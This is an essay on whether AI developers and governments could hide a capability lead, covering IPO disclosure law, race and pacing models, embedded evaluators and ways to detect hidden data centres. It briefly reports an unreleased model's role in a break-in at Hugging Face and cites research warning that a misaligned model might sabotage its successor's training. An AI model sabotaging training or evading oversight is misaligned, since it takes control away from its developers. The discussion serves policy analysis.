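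There are good reasons to believe the employees. They accused their own executives of losing touch with the danger and said they feared profits would come first. Ending the training of new models would hurt their employers and, in many cases, the value of their own shares. Unreleased models had also already done harm, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

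The same report could also work as an advertisement. Readers learned that both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale, which nobody outside the companies could check. Anthropic had been on the stock market for five days, and investors expected OpenAI to follow. David Hsu, a Wharton professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, observed that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

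If Anthropic's executives thought fear would help sell shares, they made little use of it in the company's prospectus. thezvi complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and makes the company sound as normal as possible. The 93 pages of risk factors are little evidence either way, because thorough warnings protect a company from lawsuits if something later goes wrong.

The employees' warnings were probably sincere, given what they were asking for. Marketing is a more plausible motive when a company chooses which result to publish and when, as OpenAI did with its manuscripts, though outsiders could check many of the proofs. Either way, a rival learns that a stronger model exists, so sincere warnings from staff would undermine a company's attempt to hide its lead as much as boasts from its executives would.

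### What a listed company may leave out

US securities law discourages companies from boasting when they are about to sell shares. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. The notice was brief and issued under a rule that tightly limits what such announcements can contain. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts that Anthropic later published. Later drafts dropped a claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" and replaced a figure for revenue per employee that projected current sales forward with one based on the previous 12 months. The *Docket* infers that the regulator's staff asked for the changes, though their letters were not yet public.

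The law discourages companies from understating an advance as well as from exaggerating it. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders who had sold their stock sued a company that had falsely denied holding merger talks. The Supreme Court ruled that such a denial can be unlawful if a reasonable investor would have thought the talks important. It treated "no comment" as silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the court held that silence breaks the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company has said misleading.

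A listed company can therefore often decline to discuss an internal model, but it has less freedom to understate the model's abilities. If it knowingly makes a false claim that its best system is only slightly better than last year's, investors who sold their shares too cheaply may have a legal claim. Silence is riskier in a prospectus, where a company is liable for omitting important facts that the rules require it to disclose.

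To raise money while keeping secrets, Anthropic relied partly on general statements. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the company told investors it may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. Rivals can read these statements too, and they learn that internal models matter a great deal to Anthropic, but not how good the latest one is.

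The Riemann proof shows how a listing can delay news. Alpöge told Amodei about it before Anthropic had set its share price.

| Date in November 2026 | The proof | The listing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (Sunday) | Alpöge messages Amodei | Investors are considering a range of $70 to $78 a share |
| 18 | Not public | Anthropic sets the price at $83 |
| 19 | Not public | Trading begins, and the shares end the day up 17% |
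| 20 | Alpöge releases the proof | The shares fall 8.5% |
| 21 | Lean users certify it | Markets closed |

Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect", according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), a repost of another site's article. He did not name the constraint, but the listing is the obvious candidate. He rejected the "cynical view" that he had timed the news to help the company. The dates partly support him, because an announcement before the 18th would have helped the share price more, although lawyers might have forbidden one. His quoted remarks do not mention rivals, even though OpenAI's pursuit of the Navier–Stokes problem had given him reason to worry about them.

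Whether buyers needed to know about the proof is debatable. The hypothesis has no immediate practical use, but the proof was strong evidence of what Anthropic's internal model could do. The fall in the share price on the 20th doesn't settle the matter, because AI stocks in general were falling that day.

Employees who know about a hidden model create another legal problem, because they can't legally trade on that knowledge. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that after some early chances to sell, most Anthropic staff must set the price and date of their sales well in advance. This lets executives share sensitive information more freely inside the company, but more people can then leak it. Anthropic tried to limit leaks about the listing itself by telling some of its 22 banks to put no more than four people on the work. According to Khaleej Times' *Like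 SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026), the banks found a way around the limit, and Reuters had published many details of a draft weeks before it became public.

### When understatement would pay

An example with invented numbers shows what a company would have to weigh. Suppose it has an internal model that would earn $2 billion a month in profit if sold. Playing the model down and keeping it off the market for six months costs $12 billion. Using it privately, such as to speed up the company's own research, is worth $0.5 billion a month, which recovers $3 billion. Meanwhile, the company sells shares worth $80 billion. Investors pay 10% less than that because they don't know how good the model is, so the existing owners lose another $8 billion.

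The net cost is $17 billion. If secrecy has an even chance of delaying rivals by four months, the expected gain is two months, so each month of extra lead has to be worth more than $8.5 billion. If the company doesn't need to sell shares, and private use is worth $1.5 billion a month, the net cost falls to $3 billion and the threshold to $1.5 billion per month of lead. Secure funding and valuable private uses can therefore make an otherwise very expensive policy reasonable.

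Anthropic does not have secure funding in this sense. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that at the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments and about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing. Even with the money from the listing, its cash would cover only about a quarter of those commitments. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so they could overrule shareholders who objected to hiding a model, but they would still need sales to pay for the computers. Sharma recommends that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. A company could use the same calculation to work out how long it could afford to keep a model hidden.

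The number of people who know a secret matters as much as the money. Even if each person had only a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year, a secret known to all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees would have about a 0.5% chance of lasting the year, compared with 95% for one known to 50 people. A company could restrict a model to a small team, but it would then lose much of the benefit of using the model throughout its research.

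Large gains from private use are also difficult for a listed company to hide. Some of the people who spoke to Axios favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling products built with them. Competitors could get an idea of what the models could do from both the products and the accounts. Anthropic now has to publish quarterly results, and its prospectus already gave revenue per employee as more than $6.6 million. If a hidden model let the same staff produce twice as much, competitors would probably see the effect within a few quarters. A private company with one patient owner, or a laboratory inside a much larger business, would reveal far less.

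## Hidden models and agreements to slow down

In the patent-race models, the worst outcome for a firm is losing. AI developers also worry about accidents that would hurt everyone, including the winner. Several newer race models include this shared danger, so researchers can use them to study whether hiding a lead makes the race safer.

### What a state does when it knows its rival's strength

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each has a fixed research capability and decides how much performance to give up for safety. For example, a state that chooses a safety level of 0.5 loses 0.5 units of performance and, if it wins, has an even chance of avoiding a disaster that would hit both states. "Decisiveness" measures how much a small advantage in performance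 improves the chance of winning. "Enmity" measures how much a state loses if its rival wins without a disaster.

The model has three information settings:

- Unknown: neither state knows even its own capability.
- Private: each state knows only its own.
- Public: each state knows both.

The unknown setting is never riskier than the private one, because a state that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Few real states know so little, so the comparison between private and public matters more.

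This example assumes the most decisive race possible, in which the better performer always wins, and an enmity of 0.9. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the capability gap between the two states divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1. If they are private, it is the leader's own capability divided by 1.9. For a leader with a capability of 0.95, these formulas give the following risks.

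| Rival's capability | Risk of disaster if capabilities are public | Risk if they are private |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 (close behind) | 90% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 (far behind) | 0% | 50% |

A leader that knows its rival is far behind can be fully safe and still win, but if it knows the rival is close, almost any caution could lose it the race. Averaged over all possible pairs of states, public knowledge is safer in less decisive races and can be riskier in very decisive ones. In one simulation, the change comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance advantage of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning.

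The private setting differs from the usual case of a hidden lead because the leader knows as little about its rival as the rival knows about the leader. A leader that hides its progress but has good intelligence about its rival could choose its own safety level with full information. The danger would then come mainly from the rival, which might cut corners on safety because it overestimates the leader.

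Emery-Xu and colleagues think this happened in the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible information about the real Soviet program might have prevented the build-up.

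Their example of secrecy that avoided a race is South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990. It is weak evidence, because South Africa also feared isolation and its neighbours had little ability to build a bomb, whether or not they knew about South Africa's.

### Racing and pacing

Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to later work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published in September 2026, examines when two rivals would hold back without a government forcing them to.

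At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development, from zero to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed rate below full speed. Neither firm is in danger while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk can grow as the more capable firm gets further above the threshold. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

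The paper compares racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which firms that are level at the threshold advance together at the speed of safety. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait for it.

An example with invented numbers shows when each pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose a firm's own full-speed progress makes its profits grow by 40% a year, and a rival's full-speed progress takes 20 percentage points off that growth. Safety advances at half of full speed, firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and the risk above the threshold is constant.

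Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms pace and by 20% if both race, so racing is worth the danger to them only if the risk of disaster is below 10% a year. But if a firm's rival is racing anyway, the firm's profits stagnate if it paces and grow by 20% if it races, so it may keep racing at risks of up to 20%.

| Annual risk of disaster above the threshold | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing only |
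| 10% to 20% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Pacing, but not racing |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race. Below 10%, they race even though a disaster might harm many people outside the industry, because the model's firms count only their own profits.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the two boundaries would fall to 5% and 10%. Restraint also depends on how far the race has already gone. With a 15% annual risk, two firms that are level with each other but above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up with them within about a year.

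### How a hidden model weakens restraint

The paper then assumes that each firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, until the firm deploys them. A firm in a pacing equilibrium holds back because its rival would start racing if the rival discovered a breach. In the example, if the rival discovers the breach a year late, the cheating firm gains half a year's worth of full-speed progress before the rival reacts. The rival never closes that gap, because both firms then move at full speed.

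The paper's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive in the example.

| Annual risk of disaster | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 11% | 6 months |
| 12% | 13 months |
| 15% | 3.1 years |
| 18% | 7.1 years |
| 20% or more | Pacing can survive any lag |

Anthropic used its first Claude internally for well over six months before launching it, and used Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before announcing it. In the example, lags of this length matter only if the risk is just above 10%. But AI companies have recently grown much faster than the firms in the example. If all the example's annual rates were five times as high, its lags would be a fifth as long, so a lag of 3.1 years would become about seven and a half months.

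The model may understate the danger of hidden AI models, because it assumes that an AI model creates no risk until its developer deploys it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI testing organization Apollo Research, argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using an AI model internally. For example, an AI model with the wrong goals might sabotage the training of its successor long before release.

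People who argue for hiding a lead usually assume that the rivals have no agreement and no prospect of one. That is a fair assumption where the risk is too low to support pacing, but in this model the rival is then already working at full speed, so the leader gains nothing by trying not to provoke it. Where the risk is high enough, firms can hold back even if they can't see each other's latest work. Secrecy does the most harm at intermediate levels of risk, where it can destroy restraint that both firms would prefer. A firm that hides a strong model to avoid starting a race also looks the same from outside as one that is cheating on an agreement.

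### Detecting a stop, and detecting a breach

In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper from July 2026, Fudenberg and Koh find an exception to the idea that more transparency is always better. In their model, a firm that stops can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the delay tends to be long, a firm that stops loses ground while the danger continues. Both firms may then race until disaster strikes, which is certain to happen eventually.

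Faster detection solves this problem but can create another. Each firm would prefer to stop second, and if it will quickly learn that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation. When each firm has only moderate trust that its rival is rational, somewhat faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, but still faster detection restores it.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, looks at the opposite problem, a country that secretly resumes work during a pause. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted, because most of its progress comes from the leader's ideas and it has fewer of them left to learn from as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. After two years, the follower could secretly catch up in less than six months, so the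 leader would have to detect a breach much sooner.

Faster detection needs more monitoring, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, that point comes after 18.9 months. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if monitoring were twice as expensive, the agreement could not start. These figures are illustrative and rest on assumed payoffs, but they are far short of the five years in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under that plan, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, inspectors would count chips, and companies would train models only in audited data centres.

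Gan also finds that slowing the spread of the leader's ideas gives the leader more time to respond to a breach. Protecting ideas from theft can therefore help a pause last, but secrecy about each side's progress makes a pause harder to enforce.

### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that competitors calculate carefully. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a race against one rival. In every round, each side chose either Safe development, which moved it one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more.

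The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won a prize worth £2. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe then had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The share was 64% in the group with the lowest maximum risk and 56% in each of the other two. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

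They then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. In the fullest statistical models, a player who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by 34% in one model and 27% in another. Only the first result was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.048, against 0.113 for the second). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

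The experiment also provides little direct evidence about hidden leads. Players always saw each other's positions, and a setback hurt only the winner. Still, if companies behave at all like the participants, they may care more about a rival's conduct than about the size of its lead. A company that hides its best model also hides any care it is taking with that model, so its rivals have no example to copy.

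### The pacing proposals of 2026

In January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Amodei added that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

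In September, Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front.

A laboratory that slows down alone reduces risk much less than it would if the whole industry slowed down with it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) quantifies this in a model that starts with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one laboratory cuts its research and its rivals respond in their own interest, the risk falls to 57%. This 18-point drop is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to every laboratory.

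All these proposals need a way to check what companies are doing before they release anything. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of September, the leading American developers also signed a voluntary White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### What the evaluators can see and publish

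Outsiders used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research points out that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator inside an AI company can watch training, talk to staff and examine the company's own monitoring.

In October, Anthropic began giving this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less access, and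 SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs permission to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Neither Anthropic's explanation nor Reuters' account of the negotiations mentions a fear that rivals would speed up if they learned how good an internal model was.

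OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. The thezvi blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

The companies also choose who inspects them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that inspectors should have no other significant business with the companies they inspect.

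### What the law requires, and who receives it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Outsiders can't obtain these summaries under the state's public-records law. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

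The California law also limits understatement, because it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their frontier models. A company can stay silent about how well an unreleased model writes software, but it may break the law if it plays down the model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles the California law but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will exceed a set amount of training computation. The Commission keeps trade secrets confidential but must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. Most of the Act's duties concern models that companies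 put on the European market, so it is less clear whether the Act covers a model used only inside the company.

A regulator that receives a confidential report can act on a danger without giving a competitor any reason to hurry. A leader that worries about provoking its rivals therefore has no good reason to hide a dangerous model from its own government, as long as the government can keep the report secret. But a competitor may learn from METR's published assessments, even with the redactions, that a much stronger model exists.

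Confidential reports do little to support an agreement between rivals, however, because each side needs evidence that the other is keeping to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that an embedded evaluator could supply this evidence by tracking internal progress and making it known before deployment. The evaluator might only have to confirm that a company had stayed within an agreed limit, without giving test scores or methods. The American and European laws don't provide for this, because they set no limit on capability for an evaluator to check. In an agreement with China, Beijing would also have little reason to trust an evaluator that an American company had chosen.

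## Whether a state could hide a lead in AI

A government could hide an AI project from a rival more easily than a company could in some ways, because it could pay for the work without customers or shareholders and prosecute employees who talked. The idea of a national project is already public. In 2024, a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI based on more than 100 interviews, examined how the United States could set up and secure such a project.

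### The case for a quiet project

The argument for keeping such a project secret is that a rival would speed up if it learned how far behind it was, that a government can build advanced AI without the rival noticing, that secrecy would not slow the project much, and that the government could then use its undisturbed lead to make the technology safe.

A rival can speed up only if it is not already moving as fast as it can. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they advise the United States not to provoke it. That supports the argument for secrecy. But China is short of advanced chips, so if its leaders became alarmed, they might give AI a higher priority well before its development sped up.

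Secrecy would probably slow the project. It could hire only people with security clearances, which would exclude many foreign researchers, and it could not sell its models to help pay for computers. In the worked example at the start, if secrecy slowed the leader by a tenth, the leader had to be noticeably more certain that its rival would be alarmed before hiding made sense.

The weakest part of the argument is the hope that a government would use its lead to work on safety. A government that expects the first country with AGI to dominate the others has an obvious reason to use the extra months to get further ahead. Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). A secret project would also have fewer outsiders to point out mistakes, and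 its lead over the rival would not help if it lost control of its own system.

Whether the rival would notice depends on what it can observe, and there are published estimates for some of this.

### Chips, buildings and power

Advanced AI chips are hard to obtain without leaving records, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research organization Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the others, and they treat that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

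Smuggled chips can escape these records. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. The estimate relies on indictments and press investigations, so the true total is probably higher. The median would fill six clusters of 100,000, but only if one buyer could collect chips that arrived through many separate channels.

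A large data centre is also easy to recognise from above. According to Epoch AI's guide to its methods, the main signs in satellite images are cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation, which in China often has a roof. Cooling equipment is the most useful sign, but Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this sign disappears as sites get smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible outside | Can satellites identify it if nobody hides it? |
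|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on a fairly small building | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No |

The 10,000-chip boundary comes from one test of an image-classification program, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that intelligence agencies may do better, but also that a government trying to hide a site may defeat methods that work on ordinary ones. They conclude that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

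Electricity use may not reveal a secret AI data center. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100 chips would need about 130 MW. They point out that some naval reactors produce that much, so a government might be able to generate the power secretly. A 10 MW site could draw from the grid and blend in with smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, which also run day and night.

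*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a government could perhaps completely conceal an underwater data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents once it was running. But satellites watching shipyards and cable-laying vessels would probably spot its construction or maintenance, and large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repair. An underground site would be much easier to maintain, and its builders could pass off the digging as mining.

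In the newsletter article *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suggests that a 1,500-acre military complex under construction in Beijing could hide an AI data centre. The complex has enough space for one, is guarded and shows signs of underground work. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a data centre there.

A site small enough to hide may be too small to produce a lead. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the power needs of the leading machines had been doubling every year, and the largest needed about 300 MW in March 2025. At that rate, the largest would have needed about 850 MW by autumn 2026. That is more than six times the power needed by the 100,000-chip site that Koopmanschap and Barten think would be difficult to hide.

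A government could train a secret model in a data centre that everyone knows about, alongside ordinary commercial work, so it wouldn't have to hide the building to hide its lead. Most research on hidden data centres is about cheating on a treaty that requires countries to declare their chips. Without such a treaty, a rival can see a huge site in Texas or Inner Mongolia without knowing how good the models inside are.

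### People and spies

Flyorov inferred in 1942 that the Americans had a bomb project because physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A lack of publications would reveal much less in AI, because leading companies already keep many methods unpublished for commercial reasons. A rival would learn more from job changes, such as several specialists leaving different companies in the same month without naming a new employer. Even such departures are ambiguous in China, where travel limits already keep some researchers out of public view.

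Spies could discover AI development that satellites can't detect. Scher and Thiergart include informants, accidental leaks and whistleblowers among the ways to detect secret development, and consider these methods usable within a year. American laboratories may be especially vulnerable to spying. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes Gladstone's finding that their security is "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". If so, Chinese intelligence might have access from the start to an American project that began by taking over existing laboratories.

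However, a spy's report doesn't necessarily make a rival try to catch up. Soviet leaders had detailed reports on the American bomb for years before they gave their own project enough money. A spy inside an AI laboratory would have to convince officials who may never have used the model and may suspect a trick.

### How soon a rival would find out

Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate how long a hidden site would take to find. The closest published figures come from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an American-Chinese agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

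That decade is the time the hidden project would need to succeed, not the time inspectors would need to find it. The project would take that long because it would have very little computing power compared with everyone else. The estimate assumes that the two countries cooperate and monitor each other's declared chips. *Additional research for Plan A* calls its analysis a best guess and says that members of the team had different intuitions about it.

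Several weak clues can together expose a secret project, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rival watches chip sales, power use, construction, researchers' careers and its own spies' reports, and each has an independent 20% chance of exposing the project in a given year. The project would then have a 33% chance of staying secret for one year and an 11% chance of staying secret for two. Hiding it inside an ordinary commercial data centre might make the first three useless to the rival, which would raise those chances to 64% and 41%.

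### Why better algorithms are harder to see

A developer can improve a model by using more chips or by finding a method that gets more from the same chips. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s wants the effect of ten times as much computing power. Buying the chips would raise its power demand from about 130 MW to 1,300 MW, and its rival could watch the construction. A method that is ten times as efficient would have the same effect without any new construction or additional power.

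Nuclear weapons programs also have some parts that are easier to hide than others. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that making nuclear fuel for a bomb requires large plants or produces detectable emissions, while the final work on the weapon needs only a small laboratory. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the fuel. The equivalent for AI is monitoring chips, but this works less well because the number of chips needed for a given level of AI keeps falling, whereas a bomb always needs a certain amount of fuel.

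Better methods can also make the chips themselves harder to find. In the newsletter *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a Google DeepMind technique that cut the communication needed between distant data centres during training by a factor of 100. If a government could spread 100,000 chips over 100 sites, each site would be about as conspicuous as a supermarket. The government would still have to buy the chips, connect the sites and keep many more people quiet.

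A country can't hide its methods completely. Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, so a country with few chips is less likely to find many. Researchers who leave also take the methods they know with them. But even a rival that could count every chip may misjudge a model's abilities by a large factor, and in practice it can't count them all. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its title question as unanswered, and tries to answer it both by adding up China's chip supplies and by working back from what Chinese models need. China's official total, 1,882 exaflops, is more than 6,000 times what its machines on the TOP500 list suggest, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), although the two figures are not directly comparable.

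### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, predicts a more violent reaction to a visible lead than extra effort or sanctions. It argues that a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance will sabotage the project before it succeeds, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. Since every leading state can do this to the others, none can expect such a bid to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

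If they are right, a leader has a stronger reason to hide. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists concealing facilities among the ways to prevent an attack, along with hardening them, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. But deterrence by sabotage depends on each side seeing the other's progress. A leader that hides successfully escapes the threat of sabotage that was supposed to restrain it, and a rival that knows this may attack on weaker evidence.

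Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack at all. Officials who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not do enough damage. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so bombing the other's data centres over apparently harmless research would be extremely dangerous. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept such a risk again if it could clearly see that its rival's AI was improving itself.

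James Fearon, in the same collection as Mueller, gives another reason for restraint. He argues that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one strike or build a perfect defence against them. A country with a secure deterrent could therefore survive falling behind. Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe, and they may fear a disarming strike even if it is technically infeasible.

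There is little evidence for the sabotage theory, because no government is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop it from taking the lead. The theory also assumes that the project depends on a few critical sites. A lead based on methods that many researchers know and many data centres use would be much harder to destroy.

### Whether a rival will assume the worst

A rival that finds no secret project can relax only if it would probably have found one if one existed. Suppose it starts out 20% confident that one exists. If its surveillance had an 80% chance of detecting such a project and detects nothing, its confidence should fall to about 5%. With only a 30% chance of detection, it should fall to about 15%.

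Suppose also that falling behind unprepared would be ten times as bad as speeding up unnecessarily. Because the feared loss is so much larger, even a modest suspicion justifies speeding up, in this case anything above 10%. A rival that has found nothing therefore keeps its pace if its surveillance is good but accelerates if its surveillance is poor.

A state that hides a lead in AI to avoid provoking its rival faces a serious problem, because the better it hides, the less its silence reassures anyone. Suspicion can persist even when a rival has nothing to hide. In the Soviet germ-weapons program, KGB officers kept telling scientists about an American program that no longer existed.

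Sarah Kreps thinks this uncertainty is the main danger. In her view, states are most likely to misjudge each other in the period before AGI arrives, so a faster, more open race could be safer than a slow, secretive one. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leaves too little time for precautions. Both could be right, since a leader could disclose more about its progress without moving faster, though in a close race its rival might then speed up.

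Governments can also underreact. The complacency that Rendall and colleagues describe might keep officials calm even when they have good evidence of a rival's lead. Secrecy would then gain the leading state little, because its rival would have ignored an open lead too, at least until a public demonstration made the lead unmistakable.

Exchanging information might reduce suspicion, but it is harder for AI than for missiles. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree to make military systems recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks. That could reassure a rival that a particular system was civilian, but it would not reveal how capable the best civilian model was.

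### China's choice about its strongest models

In 2026 a debate began over whether China would keep releasing its best models. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering "potentially restricting overseas access" to the most advanced ones. Later that month, Xi Jinping praised openness in a speech at a major AI conference in Shanghai, but said AI must always remain under human control. Chinese companies were still releasing strong models that month.

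ChinaTalk wrote three fictional scenarios about how Beijing might handle a Chinese model as capable as Mythos, which it called GLM 6.

- The developer releases the model for anyone to download. The United States responds by pressing its own laboratories to release something comparable.
- Ministries and large state companies get the model first. They look for flaws in their own systems, while the security service looks for ways into foreign ones. Officials then delay a wider release because nobody wants the blame if it goes wrong, and the public eventually gets a weakened version.
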